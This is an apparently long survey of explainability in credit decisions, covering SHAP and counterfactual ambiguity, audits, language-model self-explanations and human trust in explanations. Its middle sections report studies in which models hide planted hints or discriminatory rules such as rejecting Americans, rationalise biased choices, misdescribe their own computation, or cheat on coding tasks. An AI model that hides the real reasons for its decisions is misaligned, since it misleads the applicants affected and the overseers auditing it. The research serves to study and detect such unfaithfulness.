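*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the freedom to choose an explanation is a general reason not to rely on post-hoc explanations in disputes. The argument begins with the different interests of the people giving and using them. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A lender that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an interest in giving one that is hard to challenge.

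The argument then needs the lender to have a real choice, and Bordt and colleagues demonstrate several:

- **The method.** For one person in a dataset about incomes, SHAP gave a large value to the first of 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.
- **The counterfactual.** In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
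- **The model.** Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions agreed.
- **The reference data.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with their own group instead of everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

The applicant sees only the explanation the lender picked and cannot tell what the alternatives were. An explanation's appearance also reveals little about the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96 per cent accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

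Bordt and colleagues argue that even an expert with the source code and the training data could confirm only that an explanation was consistent with the model, not that it was the correct one, because a complicated black box has no unique true reason for its decisions. Researchers have produced deliberately misleading explanations in experiments, but even an honest lender has to choose among consistent explanations, and nothing stops it from choosing the one that suits its interests.

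They conclude that in a dispute these explanations are of little use at best, and at worst make a decision look objective when it is not. An examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly.

Bauer and colleagues described much the same problem three years later. They expect lenders to emphasise things borrowers can control, such as how much of their available credit they use, and to play down biases in the model or data. They add that a company selling credit scores answers mainly to the banks that buy them, not to the people it scores.

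The three rows of SHAP values are correct answers to three different questions. So the claim that there is no true reason goes too far, at least if it suggests that one explanation is as good as another. It is also true that the lender would have approved this applicant without the postcode flag, whichever method the lender prefers. But the lender controls which of these facts the applicant hears.

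Bordt and colleagues are more convincing about the examiner, who can learn more from the model than from the lender's account of it. But most refused applicants have no examiner acting for them. A selective explanation may be the only information they get, and a true counterfactual at least gives them something definite to dispute.

### Taking the choice away from the lender

One response is to require the lender to commit to its method, settings and reference point before it decides any cases. It could not then compare one applicant with low-paid people and another with people from the same area, depending on which made the letter look better. But it could still commit to a rule that suits it. Every applicant the loan model refuses lives in a flagged postcode, so if the lender always compared applicants with someone from a flagged postcode, its letters would never have to mention postcodes.

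It therefore matters who sets the method and why. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference point close to the approval limit, and a regulator could use this kind of argument because it rests on the purpose of the notice rather than the lender's convenience. Even if a regulator set the method, the lender could choose among equally accurate models, and that choice can also change the reasons in the notice.

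Another response is to let an auditor run the tool. The lender then no longer controls the settings, but the auditor may have little reason to use the tool at all. Bordt and colleagues, like Bilodeau and colleagues, recommend direct tests instead. Cickovic and Serafino also suggest examining how a model's output changes under "what if" variations in its inputs. An auditor who resubmitted every refused loan application without the postcode flag would learn that every refusal depended on the postcode, which none of the three rows of SHAP values shows.

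Direct testing has limits too. An auditor needs access to the model that actually made the decisions, and enough time and skill to choose good tests. Bordt and colleagues say researchers still have to work out which legally relevant properties an auditor can check by querying a model. A test can show that refusals depend on postcodes, but not whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

Bauer and colleagues propose an independent intermediary between lenders and the public. Lenders would give it their models, training data and documentation in confidence. Rejected applicants could ask for a report on their case, which might combine SHAP values with counterfactuals. Regulators would receive reports on how each model behaves overall. Experts would check the automated results, particularly in difficult cases. The intermediary would not reveal the models, so lenders could keep their trade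 secrets.

The intermediary could be a public agency, which would be independent and could have legal power to demand information, but might be slow or lack expertise. It could also be a business that lenders pay for certified reports. That would give it a reason to please the lenders, so Bauer and colleagues would require regulatory oversight, audit standards and regular rotation.

Using a private intermediary also raises legal problems. In the European Union, the lender would still have to explain its decisions itself, so an applicant might receive two conflicting explanations. The training data often contain personal information, which the lender may not be allowed to share. If data protection law treated the intermediary as a contractor acting on the lender's instructions, the intermediary could hardly judge the lender's model independently.

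The proposal deals with the conflict of interest better than with the ambiguity. An intermediary that used SHAP would still have to choose a reference point, and its seal of approval might make one defensible answer look like the only one. But unlike an applicant, it would have the model, so it could apply one published reference point to every lender and list in each report the single changes that would have reversed the decision. The report on the 55-point refusal would have to include the postcode. Bauer and colleagues suggest starting with pilot programmes, which would measure how quickly the reports arrive and how often they help to resolve disputes.

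## Do language models give their real reasons?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches explain a refusal by running tests on the model. A lender that used a language model to assess applications could instead ask it why it refused someone, and would get an answer in clear English at almost no extra cost. That answer may be a rationalisation, because a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any decision.

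A lender might also want a language model to explain decisions that it did not make. There are three possible uses:

- explaining a refusal that the language model itself decided on
- writing up a refusal that a separate scoring model produced
- drafting reasons for a refusal that a loan officer decided on

Most of the research is about language models that explain their own decisions.

### How a language model writes an explanation

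A language model writes text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. To choose each piece, it performs a large calculation on all the text so far, including the lender's instructions, the application and its own earlier words. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's language model, Claude, performs billions of computations for every word it writes. The model learns its methods of calculation in training, and even its developers don't understand most of them.

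A lender can ask a language model for reasons before or after the decision. If the lender asks before, the model writes intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, and then the decision. The chain of thought can affect the decision because the model's earlier words are part of its input. If the lender asks after a refusal, the model processes the application and the refusal and writes text that fits both. It can't look up the reason because it has no equivalent of MYCIN's history tree.

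A language model produces its written reasons by the same kind of calculation as its decision. They are not a record of how the decision was made, and a factor can affect the decision without appearing in them. For example, a flagged postcode might change the decision directly, whatever the chain of thought contained. Or it might lead the model to describe the applicant's finances more harshly in its chain of thought, and then to refuse because of that description. The written reasoning would then have led to the refusal, but a reader would not learn that the postcode had shaped it.

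### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the basic test of these explanations in 2023. They added to a question something that should not affect the answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and checked whether it appeared in the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the additions regularly changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

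A tester could do the same by adding the sentence "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one" to a loan application that a language model would normally approve. If the model then refused the application, the added sentence must have changed the decision, and a faithful explanation would have to mention it.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, many on graduate-level science, and ran 41,832 trials, enough to ask each model every question once without a hint and once with each of the six. The hints, which included a professor's opinion and information from an unethical source, changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

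| Model | Experiment | Share of changed answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of Young's 12) | Young, 2026 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of Young's 12) | Young, 2026 | 89.9% |

The rate depended more on a model's developer and training than on its size. In Anthropic's experiment, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation was not a sign of openness.

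These percentages are imprecise because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

A second paper by Young, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), illustrates this difficulty. It searches for keywords related to the hint, and by that method models mentioned the professor's opinion more openly than any other hint. In *Lie to Me*, however, opinion hints had the second-lowest rate of acknowledgement. The results probably differ because a text can mention the professor without giving the opinion as a reason for the answer. Similarly, a refusal letter could note that the applicant lives in a flagged postcode but give a different reason for the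 refusal.

The keyword search also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which may be all a user sees. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in another 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. A lender that kept only the final answers would therefore have had no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that answers omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

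Hint tests are also limited as a measure of ordinary explanations, because they show whether the text mentions one planted factor but not whether the rest of it is faithful. The hint in these tests suggests an answer, whereas most loan applications don't come with a suggested decision.

### Unstated reasons in hiring and lending

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example with no planted hint. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. The model then chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of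 the time.

The model's explanations cited traits and skills in more than 80 per cent of trials and age in more than 60 per cent, but never gender. One explanation cited the woman's problem-solving when she was the younger candidate, and another cited her experience when she was the older one. Each would look reasonable to an employer who read it alone. An employer would have to compare many answers to see that the model preferred the woman with either description, and that the qualities it cited therefore made little difference.

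Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a general measure. They use another language model to list the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and to write versions in which one concept has changed. They then calculate two quantities for each concept:

effect = average of Σ q × ln(q / p) over the changed versions

citation rate = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence

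Here p is the probability of each answer to the original question, q is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The effect is zero if the change leaves the probabilities the same. For the gender swap, the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74), or about 0.42, while the citation rate is zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and citation rates across all the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite concepts with smaller effects more often.

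Matton and colleagues applied this measure to three models and found explanations that hid social bias and, on medical questions, misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, scored highest for faithfulness on the questions about bias, so more capable models do not necessarily give more faithful explanations.

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, used the same measure to study how the wording of a request affects faithfulness. On questions about social bias, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.61 when it reasoned before answering and 0.42 when it explained its answer afterwards. On medical exam questions, a small Llama model scored 0.29 when it reasoned first and 0.42 when it explained afterwards. Each score came from only 20 questions, so the margins of error are too wide to show whether either order is better.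 On the medical questions, the most accurate of the three models (92 per cent correct) had the lowest faithfulness score, and the least accurate (44 per cent) had the highest. Those differences are also within the margins of error, but they give a lender no reason to assume that an accurate model's explanations are faithful.

The closest experiment to the loan example is *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study from 2025. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American. They instructed it to act as a loan officer, judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, and write its reasoning before its recommendation. Training rewarded the correct recommendation and format, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

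After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule. Its recommendations followed nationality in about 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new cases, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of responses, mostly in an opening summary of the application.

The reasoning did change with nationality, however. The researchers submitted two versions of an application from a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090 a year. The model described the shortfall as a minor concern and recommended approval when the man was Canadian, but described it as a sign of financial strain and recommended rejection when he was American.

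To test whether this reasoning affected the recommendation, the researchers took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the application, kept the original reasoning, and had the model write a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of recommendations stayed the same. So the recommendations mostly followed from the written reasoning, and nationality affected them mainly by changing what the model wrote. An auditor who tested only whether the reasoning led to the decision would have found that it usually did, and could have missed the discrimination.

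The researchers offer a plausible explanation for why the model's reasoning didn't mention nationality. Training strengthens patterns that already occur and lead to reward, but the original model almost never gave nationality as a reason for a loan decision, so training had no such pattern to strengthen. When they repeated the experiment with more acceptable criteria, such as age or occupation, the reasoning still named the decisive factor fairly rarely, except when the rule was to approve people whose income exceeded their expenses.

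The experiment tested one small model, which its developers had already trained to behave acceptably in conversation. That training may have made it less likely to cite nationality. The researchers used another language model to judge what counted as giving a reason. The experiment shows that a model can follow a discriminatory rule without stating it, but not how often commercial lending systems do so.

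### Looking at the calculation inside

All these experiments infer a model's reasons from its behaviour. Anthropic has also examined some of the calculation directly, using a method called circuit tracing. Researchers identify patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, work out how they affect one another, and sometimes alter a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected.

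One example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the answer while another works out its last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, which is to add the units and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

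The school method justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will also get 95, but it is a wrong account of how the model got there. A lender's language model could similarly give a reason that would justify refusing a loan when something else had caused the refusal.

Circuit tracing can also support a model's explanation of its reasoning. When Claude wrote out its reasoning for the square root of 0.64, researchers found internal activity that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the suggested number.

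A lender could not yet use this method to check its refusal letters. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short and simple requests, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model. The model may therefore have done a calculation that the method missed. Analyzing a request of a few dozen words also takes a few hours of human work, and a loan file may contain thousands of words.

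### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticize most earlier tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* for looking only for unfaithful explanations. Newer models are less likely to follow planted hints, so hint tests yield fewer cases to examine, whether or not the explanations have improved. Mayne and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

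They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. In each trial, a model answered a question about one person and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a similar person, who differed in at most two details. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

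gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they would add 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, a gain of 30 per cent. In the 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent, depending on the model. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

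This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information about how the models decide, but weaker evidence that the models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. Another model could therefore provide most of the benefit by seeing the question and the answer and suggesting a sensible reason.

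Some explanations made the predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "egregiously unfaithful" if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the weakest model and about 7 per cent for leading ones. In one case, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

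Despite that example, concealed social bias does not seem to have been the main problem. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had difficulty putting technical criteria into words.

### Right on average, wrong about one refusal

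The hint experiments and Mayne's results are compatible because they sample different cases. A hint experiment counts only answers that an improper factor has changed. Mayne and colleagues average over ordinary cases, in which the main influences are often the ones anybody would expect. The gain they found also varied by subject, from 43 per cent for diabetes to 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

The small loan model shows how an explanation can predict well and still omit what matters. Suppose a language model made exactly the same decisions as that formula, but always gave the same explanation: "I refuse people with low incomes and approve everyone else." An observer who applied this rule to the eight possible applicants would be right about six. The rule fails only for the two who have a low income but no flagged postcode, whom the model approves. An observer without the explanation who tossed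 a coin would be right about four on average. The gain is therefore

(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

This explanation's gain of 50 per cent would be higher than that of any of the 18 models in Mayne's study, but the explanation never mentions postcodes. The applicant who scored 55 would not learn from it that the flag decided the outcome. The gain would be even higher if few of the lender's applicants had a low income and no flag. Mayne and colleagues recognise this limit and warn that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

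An investigator can still resubmit the application without the flag, as with any other model. But one extra run may not be enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the nursing question 100 times for this reason. The investigator would have to compare refusal rates over many runs with and without the flag.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

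Written reasoning may be more informative when the model could not complete the task without it. Following a hint or approving Canadians takes no intermediate steps, so the model can do either without writing about it. But in a long calculation, the model may need to write down partial results and use them later.

Two findings about models that learn to exploit flaws in their training fit this argument. *Do models say what they learn?* cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models found elaborate ways to cheat on programming tasks, which takes planning, and usually described them in their chains of thought. In Anthropic's hint experiments, models learned in training to copy answers suggested by hints, which takes no planning, and mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

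For a lender, this means a chain of thought may reveal some mistakes better than others. Suppose an applicant submits a fortnightly payslip for £900. A model that worked out the monthly income in writing would multiply by 26, divide by 12 and get £1,950. If it misread the payslip, the text would probably contain "£900 a month", and an employee could spot the error. But a model can apply a rule against certain postcodes without any written working, so the text could easily leave out the kind of discrimination an investigator would most want to find.

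The boundary between the two kinds of task also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out the steps, and a more capable model can presumably do longer calculations that way. *Do models say what they learn?* leaves open how complex a model's behaviour could become without appearing in its reasoning.

Results for one model may not apply to its successor, so a lender that moved to a newer model would have to test the new model's explanations again. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent of influential hints in Anthropic's experiment, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9 per cent in Young's. Some of that difference may come from how the two studies classified answers. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models explained themselves better in some families, but found no clear trend among commercial models. They also quote Anthropic's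 statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Using a self-explanation as a lead

Self-explanations are easy to produce and partly informative, so one sensible use for them is to help decide what to test. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studied this for record matching, in which a program decides whether two records refer to the same thing. A lender does something similar when it matches an applicant to a credit file.

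Researchers asked three language models to match records from ten datasets and to explain each decision with feature attributions and counterfactuals. The explanations often changed with the wording of the request, and were only weakly related to what happened when the researchers altered the records. When asked how they had calculated the attributions, the models described different and largely inconsistent procedures.

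Testing the models from outside, with methods similar to LIME, gave much more trustworthy explanations, but each altered copy of a case requires another paid request to the model. Teofili and colleagues therefore designed a hybrid called Ellmer, which prompts the model for its reasons in several ways and first tests the features mentioned in the answers. Ellmer was up to ten times cheaper and gave explanations of similar quality. In the loan example, if the self-explanation mentioned income but not the postcode, Ellmer would test income first, and the lender would still need to test the postcode separately.

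### Writing up another model's decision

Turning a scoring model's output into a letter is an easier task for a language model, as long as it receives the right information. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this with 500 cases from the LendingClub loan data. They trained two credit models, a logistic regression and XGBoost, a more complex model that combines many decision trees. They ranked each model's 24 inputs by importance for each borrower, using the weighted inputs for the logistic regression and SHAP for XGBoost.

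Three commercial language models, given these rankings and asked to return them as a list, made one mistake in 3,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "2 Years". The models copied very accurately, but this does not show that a language model would write an accurate letter. The test allowed only a list of names, so the models could not add a false cause or misstate the direction of an effect.

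Geng and colleagues then withheld the rankings. They gave the language models the borrower's details, the predicted risk and the loan's outcome, and asked them to name the four most important inputs. The table gives the average share of these choices that matched the reference ranking. Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would give about 0.17.

| Credit model | No examples | Two worked examples |
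|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 to 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| XGBoost | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.20 to 0.38 |

Without examples, some language models did worse than random choice. They had no access to the credit model, and Geng and colleagues think they probably relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. The rankings they failed to reproduce are also imperfect, because SHAP values depend on the reference point. But a language model that has only the applicant's file and a score can only guess how the credit model combined them.

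For the 55-point refusal, a language model without further information might well cite employment history in the letter, because that is a common reason for refusing credit. Given the SHAP values, it could rank the three inputs correctly, but the values would not show that income and postcode had acted together. A trace of the score would supply that fact, and a program could then check that the finished letter included it.

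### Explaining a person's decision

If a loan officer made the decision, the language model has no formula or score to use. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting what a person will choose, writing a plausible rationale for the choice, and identifying what actually produced it. Wang argues that current evidence mostly supports claims that language models can do the first two.

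A language model might learn from past files to predict an officer's refusals very accurately and give a plausible reason for each. It could have learned that the officer usually refuses applicants from certain streets, and still write that their incomes were too low. Its predictions would be just as accurate whether the officer cared about the streets, the incomes or something else correlated with them. Even a chain of thought that faithfully described how the model made its prediction would not necessarily describe the officer's thinking.

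Wang does not rule out such explanations, but wants researchers to specify what they claim to have explained and to test that claim against a system that merely writes good reasons. One suggested test is to change or withhold the decision. A lender could give the language model the same file twice, once marked "refused" and once "approved". If it wrote an equally convincing explanation each time, neither text would be evidence of why the officer refused the loan. The lender would have to ask the officer, whose account might also be a rationalisation.

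## What do people do with the explanations they receive?

An applicant who receives an explanation for a refused loan has to decide whether to appeal, and an employee who sees the same explanation may have to decide whether to overturn the refusal. The lender decides whether its staff look at explanations at all. Researchers have run experiments on all three choices and often find that explanations make people trust a decision without making them better at judging it.

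### People who lose: more trust, fewer appeals

In 2026 researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The averages below, on seven-point scales, come from UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

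| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

These are large changes, although the average participant still leaned slightly towards appealing. But the ruling was imaginary, and the school mentions nothing that participants could have used to judge whether the explanation was true. A general description of how an AI works could hardly have helped them judge whether this ruling was right, yet it lowered their intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself (0.93 points).

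The researchers say respect accounts for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. One of them, Marius Claudy, says that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. That may well be true, but a false explanation worded just as politely could send the same signal.

People seem to care about accuracy. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, largely because of beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case. Offering a hearing before the AI judge, or making its decisions easier to interpret, narrowed the gap.

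In *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, people estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. Human-like explanations raised their trust only when the AI was highly accurate, perhaps because 20 cases gave them time to notice bad advice. But someone who has just lost a case usually sees only the explanation of their own ruling, and can learn little from it about how accurate the system is.

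Fewer appeals could therefore mean that people understand the decision better or that they examine it less. According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, letting people contest a ruling corrects errors and respects their dignity. An explanation that shows people a decision was correct saves them from a hopeless appeal, but one that only reassures them will leave some errors in place that an appeal would have corrected.

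To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know who stops appealing. Suppose the lender refuses 100 applicants who all have short job tenure and a flagged postcode. Ten of them are well paid, but the lender's software misread their payslips and recorded a low income. The figures in this table are invented.

| Reason in the refusal letter | Appeals from the 10 refused by mistake | Appeals from the other 90 | Total appeals |
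|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Low income combined with a flagged postcode | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Short employment history | 3 | 27 | 30 |

Both explanations cut appeals from 50 to 30. The faithful one alerts the well-paid applicants to the mistake, because they know their incomes are not low. The one about employment history discourages everyone equally. The Dublin researchers report the average intention to appeal, which would be the same for both letters.

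Intentions can also differ from behaviour. Hood (2023) found that people reported relying more on an AI's advice when it came with a fuller explanation, but did not actually do so. Evidence from real cases would be better, but there is very little. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected people whose own legal problems had gone through them.

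### Employees who check the AI's recommendation

An employee who reviews refusals can be in a better position than the applicant, with access to the file and the authority to change the result. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of how receiving reasons affects such reviewers. In the study, 228 evaluators decided which of 48 real entries to a global health competition should go on to the next round. The competition was run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose.

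Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and a recommendation with written reasons. They stress that the reasons were plausible text to go with the recommendation and gave no insight into how GPT-4 had reached it.

Evaluators who had AI help, with or without written reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who had none. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, but on subjective criteria evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when they received reasons. The results were similar for 72 experts and 156 other screeners, although "expert" meant someone who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it.

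Because following advice more often helps only if the advice is good, the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Their conclusions have changed between versions of the paper. In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, which covers 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and adding reasons to the recommendation brought no further improvement. In the latest version, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the recommendation without reasons improved decisions. In both versions, reasons made people more likely to follow the recommendation but did not make their decisions better than the recommendation alone did.

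According to Wright, evaluators who saw reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry, including entries the panel would have passed. They less often overruled bad advice, which the researchers call a "productive override". The panel's verdicts were opinions too, so a "mistake" in this experiment means a disagreement with the panel, not the rejection of a project that later succeeded.

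The recommendation seems to have had a larger effect than the reasons. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the research, puts agreement with GPT-4 at roughly 75 per cent in both groups that saw its advice and 54 per cent in the group that did not. If those figures are right, the reasons had little effect on how often people agreed overall and mainly changed which recommendations they accepted.

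A lender that looked only at accuracy could miss such a change. Suppose the software recommends 100 refusals, of which 20 are mistaken. An employee who sees no reasons overturns 10 of the mistaken refusals and 10 of the sound ones. With reasons, the employee overturns four of each. The employee makes 20 mistakes either way, but now 16 people are wrongly refused instead of 10, and four are wrongly given loans instead of 10, which the lender might be content with.

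### When reasons help people catch mistakes

Other experiments have found that explanations can make people accept wrong answers. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 experiment by researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft, in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. But explanations sometimes help, and this seems to depend mostly on whether readers have something to check them against.

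DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study that compared how lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin lesions from photographs, using AI predictions that sometimes came with an explanation from a language model. When the AI was right, the explained predictions improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than predictions alone did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with an explanation and by 14.6 per cent without one. Lay people often found the explanations convincing even when the researchers had deliberately made them poor.

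The doctors were harder to mislead and more likely to reject an explanation that conflicted with their own judgement. Their confidence also became a better indicator of whether they were right. But adding explanations to the predictions did not make their diagnoses more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 17.7 per cent with explanations and by 25.8 per cent with predictions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

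A doctor can compare the explanation with the photograph, but an evaluator has no similar way to check whether a health project is promising enough. This may be why Lane and colleagues' experts were swayed on subjective criteria. On objective ones, evaluators who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail an entry were more likely to overrule it, particularly if it came with reasons. They may have checked the reasons and found them wrong, or, as the researchers recognise, they may have disagreed from the start and looked for grounds to say so.

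Checking an explanation also has to be worth the effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI when they had more to gain from a correct decision, such as a cash bonus. Lane and Boussioux (2025) treat the MIT Solve evaluators' heavy mental workload as part of the setting in which reasons increased reliance. A loan employee with 200 files to clear by Friday has little incentive to question a well-written explanation.

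The content of the explanation matters too. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that explanations addressing what the reader is likely to get wrong could improve people's own decisions. For the 55-point refusal, such an explanation might be that a longer job tenure would not have changed the decision, but removing the postcode flag would have. An employee who had assumed that employment history was the problem would learn otherwise, and could check this by running the model twice.

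An explanation can alert people to a possible bias in a system without helping them tell which of its predictions are wrong. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a system that read 134,436 biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw the words behind each prediction and could overrule it. They did so 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words concerned gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they concerned the job, such as "research". These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

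### Lenders who would rather not know

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who saw an explanation. But organisations can usually choose whether to see one, and a lender that does may find that its model refuses people for inconvenient reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested how that possibility affects people's willingness to ask for an explanation.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided how to allocate a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could look at these risk scores and, in many versions of the experiment, at an explanation of them. About 80 per cent looked at the scores, but only about 45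 per cent looked at the explanations.

Some participants earned a bigger bonus if the borrower repaid. They were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. In a version of the study that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment.

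Participants were probably avoiding the subject of discrimination, not explanations in general. When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference between the two groups almost vanished. It also shrank when he presented the explanations as purely financial. Participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to overrule it, even though its recommendation was more profitable. By not looking at the explanations, participants could follow the AI without having to choose between profit and fairness.

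More than half of participants skipped the explanation, so the bonus explains only part of the avoidance. A second experiment suggests that people also fail to see when an explanation would be useful. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants first stated what they would pay to find out whether this was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate.

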